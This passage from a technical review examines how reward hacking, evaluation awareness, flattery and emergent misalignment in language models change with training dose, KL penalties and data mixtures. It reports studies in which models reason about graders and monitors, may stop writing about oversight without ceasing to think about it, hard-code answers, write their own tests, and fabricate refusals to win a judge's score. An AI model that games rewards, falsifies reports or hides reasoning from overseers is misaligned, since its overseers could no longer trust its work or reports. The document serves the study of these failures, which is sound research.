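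In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the same run more closely. The mentions stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't begun to make them everywhere. Metagaming, OpenAI's term for the broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task, increased on both kinds of test.

Two checks make it unlikely that the rise in metagaming comes from longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a test, or from a general verbal habit. In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed. In another task, awareness rose over training when the instructions said that a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when they said that a low score would.

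Although metagaming rose during training, the model did not become significantly better at telling real conversations from tests when asked afterwards. Training may therefore have changed how readily it mentions tests, not how well it recognises them. In one task where the model could mislead a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant net change. OpenAI suggests that thinking about the grader may help a model earn reward in many settings, so that training would favour it. Later runs also showed more metagaming over time, which makes a fluke less likely. Attributing the rise to a particular reward would still require a paired run, such as training a second copy on tasks where thinking about the grader can't improve the score and checking whether metagaming still increases.

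The curve also covers only reasoning the model writes down. Between the end of the capabilities run and release, metagaming on the log task fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or just stopped writing about it.

### Curves that level off

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured evaluation awareness at four stages of OLMo 3. They sampled 3,000 answers per checkpoint on an honesty test and used GPT-5.4 to look for any sign that the model thought it was being evaluated. The table gives the share of answers with at least a weak sign.

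| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The rate levels off after supervised fine-tuning in the smaller model but rises again at the end in the larger one. Heidari and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could use the models' internal activations to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations. The classifier's performance improved with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same in both models. So the larger model began to mention evaluation more often after its internal representation of the difference had stopped improving.

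A run may plateau because the KL penalty balances the reward, because every answer in a group already earns the reward, or because the learning rate has decayed to near zero. Restarting the run with a higher learning rate would test the learning-rate explanation. The height of a plateau can also depend on the starting point. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) trained vision-language models by reinforcement learning. From the base model, reward rose slowly and settled at a low level. From a checkpoint fine-tuned on 60,000 examples of faithful reasoning, reward stayed low for a while, then rose sharply to a higher plateau. An early comparison of the two runs would have missed most of the benefit of the fine-tuning.

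### Time to onset

Comparing arms at a fixed step is risky whenever a behaviour takes off at different times. The growth law with a natural gradient makes the problem easy to see. Take a behaviour that starts at 0.1% and give it three different reward advantages:

| Reward advantage | Rate at time 3 | Rate at time 20 | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 96% | 13.8 |
| 1 | 2% | over 99.9% | 6.9 |
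| 2 | 29% | over 99.9% | 3.5 |

At time 3 the two weaker doses seem to do almost nothing, and at time 20 all three seem about equally strong. The time to reach 50% separates the three doses clearly. It also reduces each run to one number, which avoids treating checkpoints from the same run as independent evidence.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the onset of reward hacking before training begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Their dataset contains 325 GRPO runs under 33 recipes, in which two small Qwen3 models solve programming problems. In most of the runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own test function and passing that. In the others, it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

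SimHack simulates a network's behaviour without modelling its parameters. For every training problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples answers, computes advantages as GRPO would, and shifts the probabilities on all the problems, including those not in the batch. It learns the sizes of these shifts from real reference runs.

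In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe, then used it to predict onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes that differed in learning rate, prompt order or the number of answers per prompt. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. As a benchmark, they split each recipe's ten real runs in half and used one half to predict the other. The error was 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies by chance.

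SimHack appears more accurate than five real runs partly because of how the ten runs were split. If one half happens to be late, the other must be early, so the gap between the halves is about twice the distance of either from the centre of all ten. A prediction exactly at that centre would therefore have an error of about 12%, close to SimHack's. The simulator seems to be about as accurate as ten runs can show, which is impressive, but this doesn't mean it predicts better than real runs of the target recipe.

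One of the eight recipes, with a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both methods. Deng and colleagues assign the last step of training to any run that never reaches onset, which would explain the zeros if none of this recipe's runs reached it. Without this recipe, the errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. It would be better to record runs without an observed onset as having onset after the last step, if at all. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can then compare the arms without assigning these runs a specific onset step.

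Under the growth law, a higher starting rate brings an earlier onset, other things being equal. In these experiments, a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset, so the starting rate alone did not reliably predict onset. Sampling more answers per prompt could make onset earlier, probably because rare hacks turn up more often. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers become scarce once only hard problems remain, so few are left to compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to choose four better orders, and in real training these delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

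That delay may overstate the change in the model. The researchers measure the hacking rate at each step on the current batch of problems (16 by default), so a different order changes which problems they measure as well as what the model learns. Leaving the most hackable problems until last would delay the measured onset even if the model's tendencies were the same. Testing every checkpoint on one fixed set of problems would avoid this, and requiring the rate to stay above half for several steps would keep a single odd batch from counting as onset.

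Steps are also an awkward unit when arms differ in batch size. One step with 64 answers per prompt uses four times as many answers as one with 16. If the model trained with 64 starts to hack after half as many steps, it has still produced twice as many answers by then, so hacking starts earlier when measured in steps but later when measured in answers.

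## KL penalties and distance from the starting model

Many papers plot their results against the KL divergence from the starting model rather than against training steps. This divergence is easy to confuse with the KL penalty that limits it. The experimenter sets the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, before training, but the divergence is an outcome of the run and depends on $\beta$, the reward, the learning rate, the number of steps and chance.

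Two models can be equally far from the starting model and behave very differently. By the earlier formula, raising a behaviour from 0.1% to 50% of replies takes a divergence of at least 2.76. Suppose another run leaves that behaviour at 0.1% but trains the model to open every reply with a greeting that used to open 6.3% of them. If nothing else changes, the divergence is $-\ln 0.063$, which is also 2.76, yet the first model shows the behaviour 500 times as often as the second. Divergence also adds up over the tokens of a reply, so a model that learns to write longer replies can diverge further without changing more per token.

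### Proxy reward and gold reward

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which examined how hard a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the quality of the replies falls. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. They held back its score, the gold reward, as the better measure for judging the result. The same model also labelled pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model gave a proxy reward, which they then optimised with a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

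They optimised in two ways, with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning (PPO). For best-of-$n$, a short calculation gives the divergence. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's replies that score below a given reply. For a single random reply, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of $n$ makes a reply $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen replies. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for them, and provided no replies tie,

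$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 replies therefore gives a divergence of 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. There is no such formula for reinforcement learning, so researchers have to estimate the divergence from sampled replies.

Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averages zero. The gold reward then followed

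$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

with different values of $a$ and $b$ for each method and proxy. In both formulas $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly the gain wears off.

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$ and its height is $a^2/(4b)$. (A caption in the paper calls $a/(2b)$ the maximum score, but it is the location of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a-b\ln d-b$, which is zero when $\ln d=a/b-1$. The peak is therefore at

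$$d=e^{a/b-1}$$

and substituting this into the formula gives a height of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The gain disappears completely at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

With invented coefficients of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{1.5}=4.48$, a divergence of about 20:

| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
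| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

An experimenter whose runs ended at KL divergences of 1, 4 and 20 would report that gold reward rises with optimisation. One whose runs ended at 20, 50 and 100 would report that it falls, and one who compared only runs at 4 and 50 would find little difference in gold reward.

The peak's location is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09. In the real experiments, $b$ fell steadily as the proxy reward model grew, while $a$ hardly changed for reinforcement learning. A curve measured with one reward model therefore can't show where optimisation against another will start to do harm.

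Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$. They then extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$, and the formula predicted the new scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Versions without this fault either predicted scores at larger divergences less accurately or needed an extra parameter.

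The amount of preference data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold reward, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

### The same distance by different routes

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain in reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can drift in ways that add divergence without changing the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak.

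Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning experiments except one, in which they trained models against the same proxy with several penalties. With stronger penalties, the runs settled at smaller divergences from the starting model. At any given divergence, though, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early.

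At a given divergence, the penalised models scored higher on the proxy reward than the unpenalised ones. A penalised model and an early-stopped model could therefore have the same divergence and gold reward but different proxy rewards, so their replies must have differed. Theory gives a reason to expect this, since the KL-penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their other training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself, so even a run with $\beta=0$ is restrained.

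### From a score to a behaviour rate

Gold reward is an average score, not the rate of any behaviour, so when it falls, the model may have started to flatter, pad its answers, invent facts, or do several of these at once. Gold reward follows the smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts, and that average can hide what happens on individual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. The reply chosen as the best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

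A rising gold score can be just as hard to interpret. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the proxy-and-gold design with language models as judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored replies from 0 to 9. Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a small judge that reasons before it scores, earned very high scores from the gold judge as well, but did so by refusing to answer. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it claimed that a platform policy forbade writing text, added a false marker for the end of the response, and then praised its own refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 replies and found this strategy throughout. As the gold score rose, the rate of fabricated refusals rose to nearly 100%.

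An experimenter who wants to use a gold-reward curve as evidence about a particular behaviour, such as flattery, first has to label that behaviour in replies from the starting model and from every arm. The experimenter can then plot the behaviour rate against $\beta$ and record the divergence reached alongside each rate. The experimenter should also check whether the proxy favours flattery by comparing its scores for the starting model's flattering and non-flattering replies.

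Neither measurement isolates the cause of the rise in flattery, because lowering $\beta$ strengthens the effect of everything in the reward. To isolate it, the experimenter needs a second sweep over the same values of $\beta$, with the advantage for flattery removed from the reward. If flattery rises as much in the second sweep, that advantage isn't the cause. Comparing the sweeps at equal $\beta$ is better than comparing them at equal divergence. Learning to flatter accounts for some of the divergence, so at equal divergence the models trained without the advantage would have changed more in other ways.

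### Win rates without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. They measured the response as a win rate, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

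In DPO, the loss multiplies the change in log-probability by $\beta$ before comparing it with the preference labels, rather than using $\beta$ to weight a separate penalty. To produce a difference of 1 after this scaling, the model has to raise the log-probability of the preferred reply, relative to the rejected one, by 10 when $\beta=0.1$ and by 20 when $\beta=0.05$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore normally moves the model further from its starting point, but how far depends on the rest of the training setup. At the same $\beta$, the smallest model reached much higher divergences than the others, and IPO generally produced lower divergences than DPO.

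Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with the loosest constraints, performance peaked after only a quarter of the data. The logarithmic formula from reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data don't favour the logarithmic formula over this simpler one. Neither formula can hold at every distance, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

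A win rate doesn't measure how often a model shows a particular behaviour, because a summary can lose for many reasons. Rafailov and colleagues examined one of these, length, by testing how well a reply's length predicted the change in its log-probability between the starting model and the trained one. Length predicted this change best in the smallest model and, at every size, in models trained to stay close to the starting model. They suggest that a model relies on simple features of the data when it has little capacity or is kept close to the starting model. If so, behaviours tied to a simple feature may appear at a lower dose than subtler ones. They measured how much of the variation length explained, not how much longer the summaries became. When they added a correction for length to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the curve changed but win rates still fell at high divergences.

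### More preference data, more room to move

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gold scores of the possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, and a share $p$ of all replies are possible answers to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain in gold reward is at most

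$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two quantities inside the braces limit the gain separately. A model that moves only a little can't concentrate on the best replies, however well the developer can identify them. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are possible answers to the prompt. The gain can't exceed that of picking the best reply the data cover, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean.

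Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow like $\ln(pM)$. Moving further than that from the starting model can't raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. This rule is approximate, because the method they use to show that the bound is nearly achievable stops improving at about half of $\ln(pM)$ when $M$ is very large. The bound also levels off without falling, so it explains why more optimisation stops helping but not why it does harm.

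Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward reached with best-of-$n$ followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely ($R^2=0.992$). A curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well (0.990), while growth in direct proportion to $M$ fitted poorly (0.571). The $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve fitted significantly better than the $\ln M$ curve only for the two larger proxies. These fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the recommended divergence only indirectly. The experiments also only selected or reweighted replies that the starting model had already written, and never trained a model against the proxies, so it remains open whether the rule holds under the extra drift of reinforcement learning.

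### Two sweeps of the penalty

Liu and colleagues varied the KL penalty while training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores without reasoning first. They used coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five models exploited the judge in a similar way, and their scores from the gold judge fell. Even with the two largest coefficients, the models still earned high scores from the judge used in training.

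Liu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier result on GPT-3, but the two findings differ. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence but did make runs settle earlier, which could keep a model from passing the peak. In the newer sweep, no penalty prevented the decline. Liu and colleagues don't report the divergence that each model reached, so the penalties may have been too weak to keep the models close to the starting model.

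A rough calculation with the logistic curve makes that plausible. GRPO scales rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so suppose that exploiting the judge is worth one unit of reward and that the starting model does it in 1% of its replies. At the optimum, the log-odds rise by $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ they rise by 10, which takes the rate to 99.5%, and smaller coefficients take it closer to 100%. The curve would be flat over the range that Liu and colleagues tested, even though the reward caused all of the exploitation. Coefficients of 0.3 and 1 would give rates of about 22% and 3%. Real GRPO training departs from this optimum, but the calculation is a reason to test larger coefficients before concluding that the penalty has no effect.

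A stronger penalty can also make things worse. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. With 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Their main measure was the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over the problems, and it started at about 0.128.

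When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty lowered this share by 0.104. Li and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the verifier rejecting each of these answers on the other 63 problems. The problems share the network's parameters, so learning to avoid an answer on those problems also made it less likely on the one where it was rewarded. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed the improvement, and the model's accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over ten seeds. The return of the accepted wrong answers would by itself have lowered accuracy to about 0.87. The rest of the loss must come from answers that the verifier rejects, which a penalised model still sometimes gives.

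The penalty pulls a model towards the starting model's behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour is better than what training would otherwise produce. In the same network, when all the problems shared one accepted wrong answer, GRPO without a penalty raised the share of wrong answers by 0.663. Even with separate wrong answers, training at the two highest learning rates increased the share. So the result shows that lowering $\beta$ can reduce a behaviour that receives full reward, but not that weak penalties are safer in general. Nobody has yet tested it in a large language model.

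### When the response is flat

If the behaviour rate stays the same across a sweep of $\beta$, its meaning depends on what else changed. An infinitely strong penalty would keep the model where it started, so the starting model serves as the zero-dose end of the sweep. In these three invented sweeps, the starting model flatters in 10% of its replies, and the values in each cell are for $\beta=0.3$, 0.1 and 0.03:

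| Sweep | KL divergence reached | Proxy reward | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 11 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.5 | 30%, 31%, 30% |
| B | 2, 8, 20 | 0.6, 1.2, 1.7 | 10%, 11%, 10% |
| C | 4, 9, 20 | 0.8, 1.3, 1.7 | 97%, 98%, 98% |

In sweep A, changing the setting apparently didn't change the delivered dose. The software may have adjusted $\beta$ to hold the divergence near a target, or the runs may have ended before the penalty had much effect. The flat response is therefore not evidence against a causal claim. Flattery rose from 10% to 30% during training, so something in the training probably caused the increase.

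Sweep B counts against the claim that optimising this reward causes flattery, because the models moved different distances from the starting model and earned clearly different rewards, and flattery had plenty of room to rise. This evidence is strong only if the variation between runs is small. One part of the reward could also favour flattery while another part cancels the effect, which the experimenter can test by removing one part at a time.

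In sweep C the delivered dose changed, but flattery was already at its ceiling under the strongest penalty. Testing how flattery depends on the dose would require larger values of $\beta$. If the divergences had differed but the proxy rewards hadn't, the extra movement away from the starting model would probably have been drift unrelated to the reward, and a flat response would again be weak evidence.

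Theory sometimes predicts a flat response for the quantity being measured. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and a rejected answer otherwise. At the KL-penalised optimum the two accepted answers keep their ratio, so wrong answers stay at 20% of accepted answers. But as the penalty weakens, accepted answers displace rejected ones, and accepted wrong answers rise from 10% towards 20% of all answers. A sweep that reports only the wrong share of accepted answers would be flat, even though the reward had nearly doubled how often the model gives an accepted wrong answer.

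Pooling accepted answers from many prompts can cause the opposite error, a false increase in the share that are wrong. As training raises acceptance on the harder prompts, those prompts contribute more of the pooled answers, and a larger share of their accepted answers may be wrong. Li and colleagues calculate that this alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057 in their experiment, even if the share stayed the same on every prompt. They avoided this error by calculating the share for each prompt and then averaging.

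## Thresholds and reversals

A threshold is a dose below which the behaviour rate hardly changes and above which it rises steeply. A reversal is a dose beyond which a stronger signal starts to make the behaviour rarer instead of more common, or vice versa. Both are much harder to establish than to spot in a plot, because ordinary training, measurement error and chance can all produce curves with the same shape.

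### Four sources of an apparent threshold

A logistic curve can look like a threshold. If each unit of dose adds $b$ to the log-odds, the rate goes from 10% to 90% over a dose range of $4.4/b$. If the tested doses are further apart than that, the rate appears to jump.

A measure can also hide early change, because of a pass/fail cut-off, an insensitive judge or prompts that rarely elicit the behaviour. Or the average may hide runs that switch completely, the all-or-none response described earlier. Finally, training may really enter a different regime, in which a model acquires something that it doesn't acquire at all at lower doses. The four sources predict different things:

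| Source | Log-odds | Seeds near the break | Finer doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep logistic curve | Straight line, including below the break | Scatter around one centre | Give intermediate rates |
| Measure that hides early change | Flat, then rising, while a more sensitive measure rises earlier | Scatter around one centre | Don't reveal the hidden change |
| Runs that switch completely | Two clusters of runs | Some near the bottom, some near the top | Change the share of switched runs |
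| Change of regime | Flat, then rising, on every measure | Start to rise at nearly the same dose | Locate the break more exactly |

These signs can mislead. For instance, a bend in the log-odds can come from the judge's errors. In the earlier example of a behaviour that starts at 0.1%, with $\beta=0.1$, raising the bonus from 0 to 0.25 and then to 0.5 adds 2.5 to the log-odds each time. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of answers that don't show the behaviour, the measured log-odds rise by only 0.7 in the first step and by 2.0 in the second. The plot then bends as it would if the regime had changed, although the model follows the logistic curve exactly.

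The spread between seeds also grows near the break because the same variation in log-odds produces a wider range of rates near 50% than near 0% or 100%. If runs differ in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5, their rates scatter by about 12 points around an average of 50% but by only half a point around 1%. With a standard deviation of 3, nearly half the runs centred on 50% would end below 10% or above 90%, even if their log-odds followed a single bell curve. Plotting each run's log-odds as well as its rate helps to distinguish this wide spread from two separate clusters.

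### A critical share of biographies

The best-documented threshold in a data mixture is for memorising facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented people with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text. They trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence about it exactly. In the main sweep, they trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens each, with 320,000 biographies making up between 10% and 45% of the text. The table gives the average accuracy over three seeds; guessing would score 0.44%.

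| Share of biographies | 10–20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The three runs at 35% had a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, so the curve can't be explained by some runs memorising most of the biographies while others memorised none. If one run had done so and the other two hadn't, the standard deviation would be around 40 points. The validation loss, which changes continuously, shows the same kind of break, so a strict measure isn't the explanation either.

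A steep logistic curve is harder to rule out with these accuracies. Between shares of 25% and 45%, the log-odds rise by 2.3, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.7, so they don't follow a straight line. But below 25%, the guessing rate would hide any real memory of less than about a tenth of a percent, so the flat part of the curve is weak evidence by itself.

Longer training gives better evidence of a threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the model with a 20% share sixteen times as long, which exposed it to each biography about 3,000 times, compared with only about 400 for the model with a 40% share. The 20% model's accuracy still stayed near zero. Above a share of 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the share, as expected if accuracy depended only on the number of exposures. Below 40%, it grew far faster as the share fell. At 25%, the model needed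 more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

Gu and colleagues explain the break by limited capacity. Suppose a model can store $M$ bits and spends $m$ of them on biographies, which contain $H$ bits in total. Leaving out constants, its average loss on the mixture is

$$r\,p\,(H-m)+(1-r)\,A\,(M-m)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is how often each fact comes up within the biography data, and $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how the loss on web text falls as the model devotes more capacity to it. A bit spent on biographies always saves $rp$. A bit spent on web text saves less and less as the model learns more of it. A model that minimises the total loss therefore spends nothing on biographies until

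$$\frac{r}{1-r}>\frac{A\alpha}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Larger models run out of valuable web text sooner, so their critical share is lower. The formula also shows that a change of regime can be gradual. As the share rises past the critical value, capacity shifts from web text to the biographies, and the shift is complete when $r/(1-r)$ has grown by a factor of $(M/(M-H))^{\alpha+1}$. With the measured $\alpha$ of 0.283, that factor is 2.4 if the biographies would fill half the model. The curve starts sharply and then rises steeply but continuously, much like the one in the table.

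The explanation made two predictions that could have failed. One is that the frequency a fact needs should fall with model size as a power law with exponent $\alpha+1$, or 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. The other is that throwing biographies away should help, because each remaining one then appears more often. Gu and colleagues tested this in a 410-million-parameter model with a fixed 20% share:

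| Biographies in the data | 320,000 | 640,000 | 720,000 | 800,000 | 1,280,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.5% | 37.5% | 39.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The scores appear to count all 1.28 million people, including those left out, so 23.5% would mean the model memorised nearly everything it saw. Learning then collapsed between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies. The share was the same throughout, so a general difficulty with low shares would not explain this pattern.

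The theory may also help explain the disagreement over counts and shares. A rule repeated in every poisoned document, such as writing gibberish after a phrase, probably takes up little capacity relative to how much it reduces the loss, whereas hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts take up a great deal. Gu and colleagues did find a similar break for a skill, calculating the slope of a line, but they expect breaks to be less sharp in varied real data, where each fact or procedure has its own critical frequency. They repeated only the 70-million-parameter sweep with several seeds, so the exact position of the other breaks is less certain.

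### Collapse in problems trained together

Some reinforcement learning methods work without correct answers by having the model answer each problem several times and rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority. This often helps at first, but after long training a model may give the same answer to every problem. He et al. found that runs with up to 128 problems were stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes a reason why the number of problems matters.

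Ding's model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. The log-odds of one answer to problem $i$ are $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is a shared tendency towards one answer on every problem. Averaged over chance, training changes them at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\overline F$ the average of $F$ over all problems and, with three answers sampled per problem, $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$. The left-hand term pushes each problem towards its current majority answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller part of the training. The other term collects the pushes from all the problems at once.

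If half the problems lean each way, the shared pushes cancel, apart from a small imbalance due to sampling. That imbalance grows as long as most problems are undecided, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%. With more problems, each one takes more steps to settle, so the imbalance has longer to grow. It overwhelms the individual preferences when $N$ exceeds roughly

$$N_c=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

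where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ the starting size of the log-odds and $F^*$ the largest value of $F$.

Ding simulated this model with 16 to 24 seeds per setting. The probability of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems grew by a factor of three or four. With one set of parameters, the midpoint of this rise was at 536 problems. In collapsed runs, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the model's own reward rose to 99.9%. At 584 problems, some runs collapsed and others did not, although they differed only in their seeds. The outcome was determined by chance within the first 100 or so of 300 passes over the data.

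Average accuracy plotted against $N$ would fall smoothly through this region, but few single runs would lie on the line. The example fits two rows of the table of sources, because an instability in the training produces the break, and near the break most runs either collapse fully or don't collapse, though some collapse partly. Three seeds at the midpoint would all agree one time in four, so a small experiment could easily put the break in the wrong place.

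Ding also tested the mechanism in a small transformer that judged which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared tendency. Adding the tendency back at increasing strength made collapse more common, until virtually every run collapsed. This is much stronger evidence for the proposed cause than the shape of the curve. Predicting the critical number was less successful. Predictions from the untrained network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse would have. In one setting the theory put almost no problems in the undecided range, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so it is still unknown whether this explains the break between 128 and 512 problems.

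### How much incorrect data makes a model misaligned

Two studies varied the share of incorrect answers in a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples and looked for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that misalignment first appeared at 25% incorrect answers for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) found that it first appeared at 75% or 90%, depending on the subject, but did not find it for code at any share.

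The two results differ too much in doses, prompts and measures to be conflicting estimates of one threshold. Wang and colleagues used 44 general prompts and counted only answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They trained three seeds of each model in their main comparison, but they don't report variation across seeds for the mixtures.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. One feature responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. This feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. At least part of the apparent threshold therefore arises because the score doesn't detect early change. However, the feature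 isn't a measure of misbehaviour, and its rise at 5% doesn't show that users would notice anything at that dose.

Ouyang and colleagues trained models at five doses. The table shows what share of the models' answers to general prompts were harmful after training on obviously or subtly wrong examples.

| Training data | 10% wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, obvious | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
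| Finance, subtle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 38.9% |
| Legal, obvious | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| Legal, subtle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Code, obvious | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

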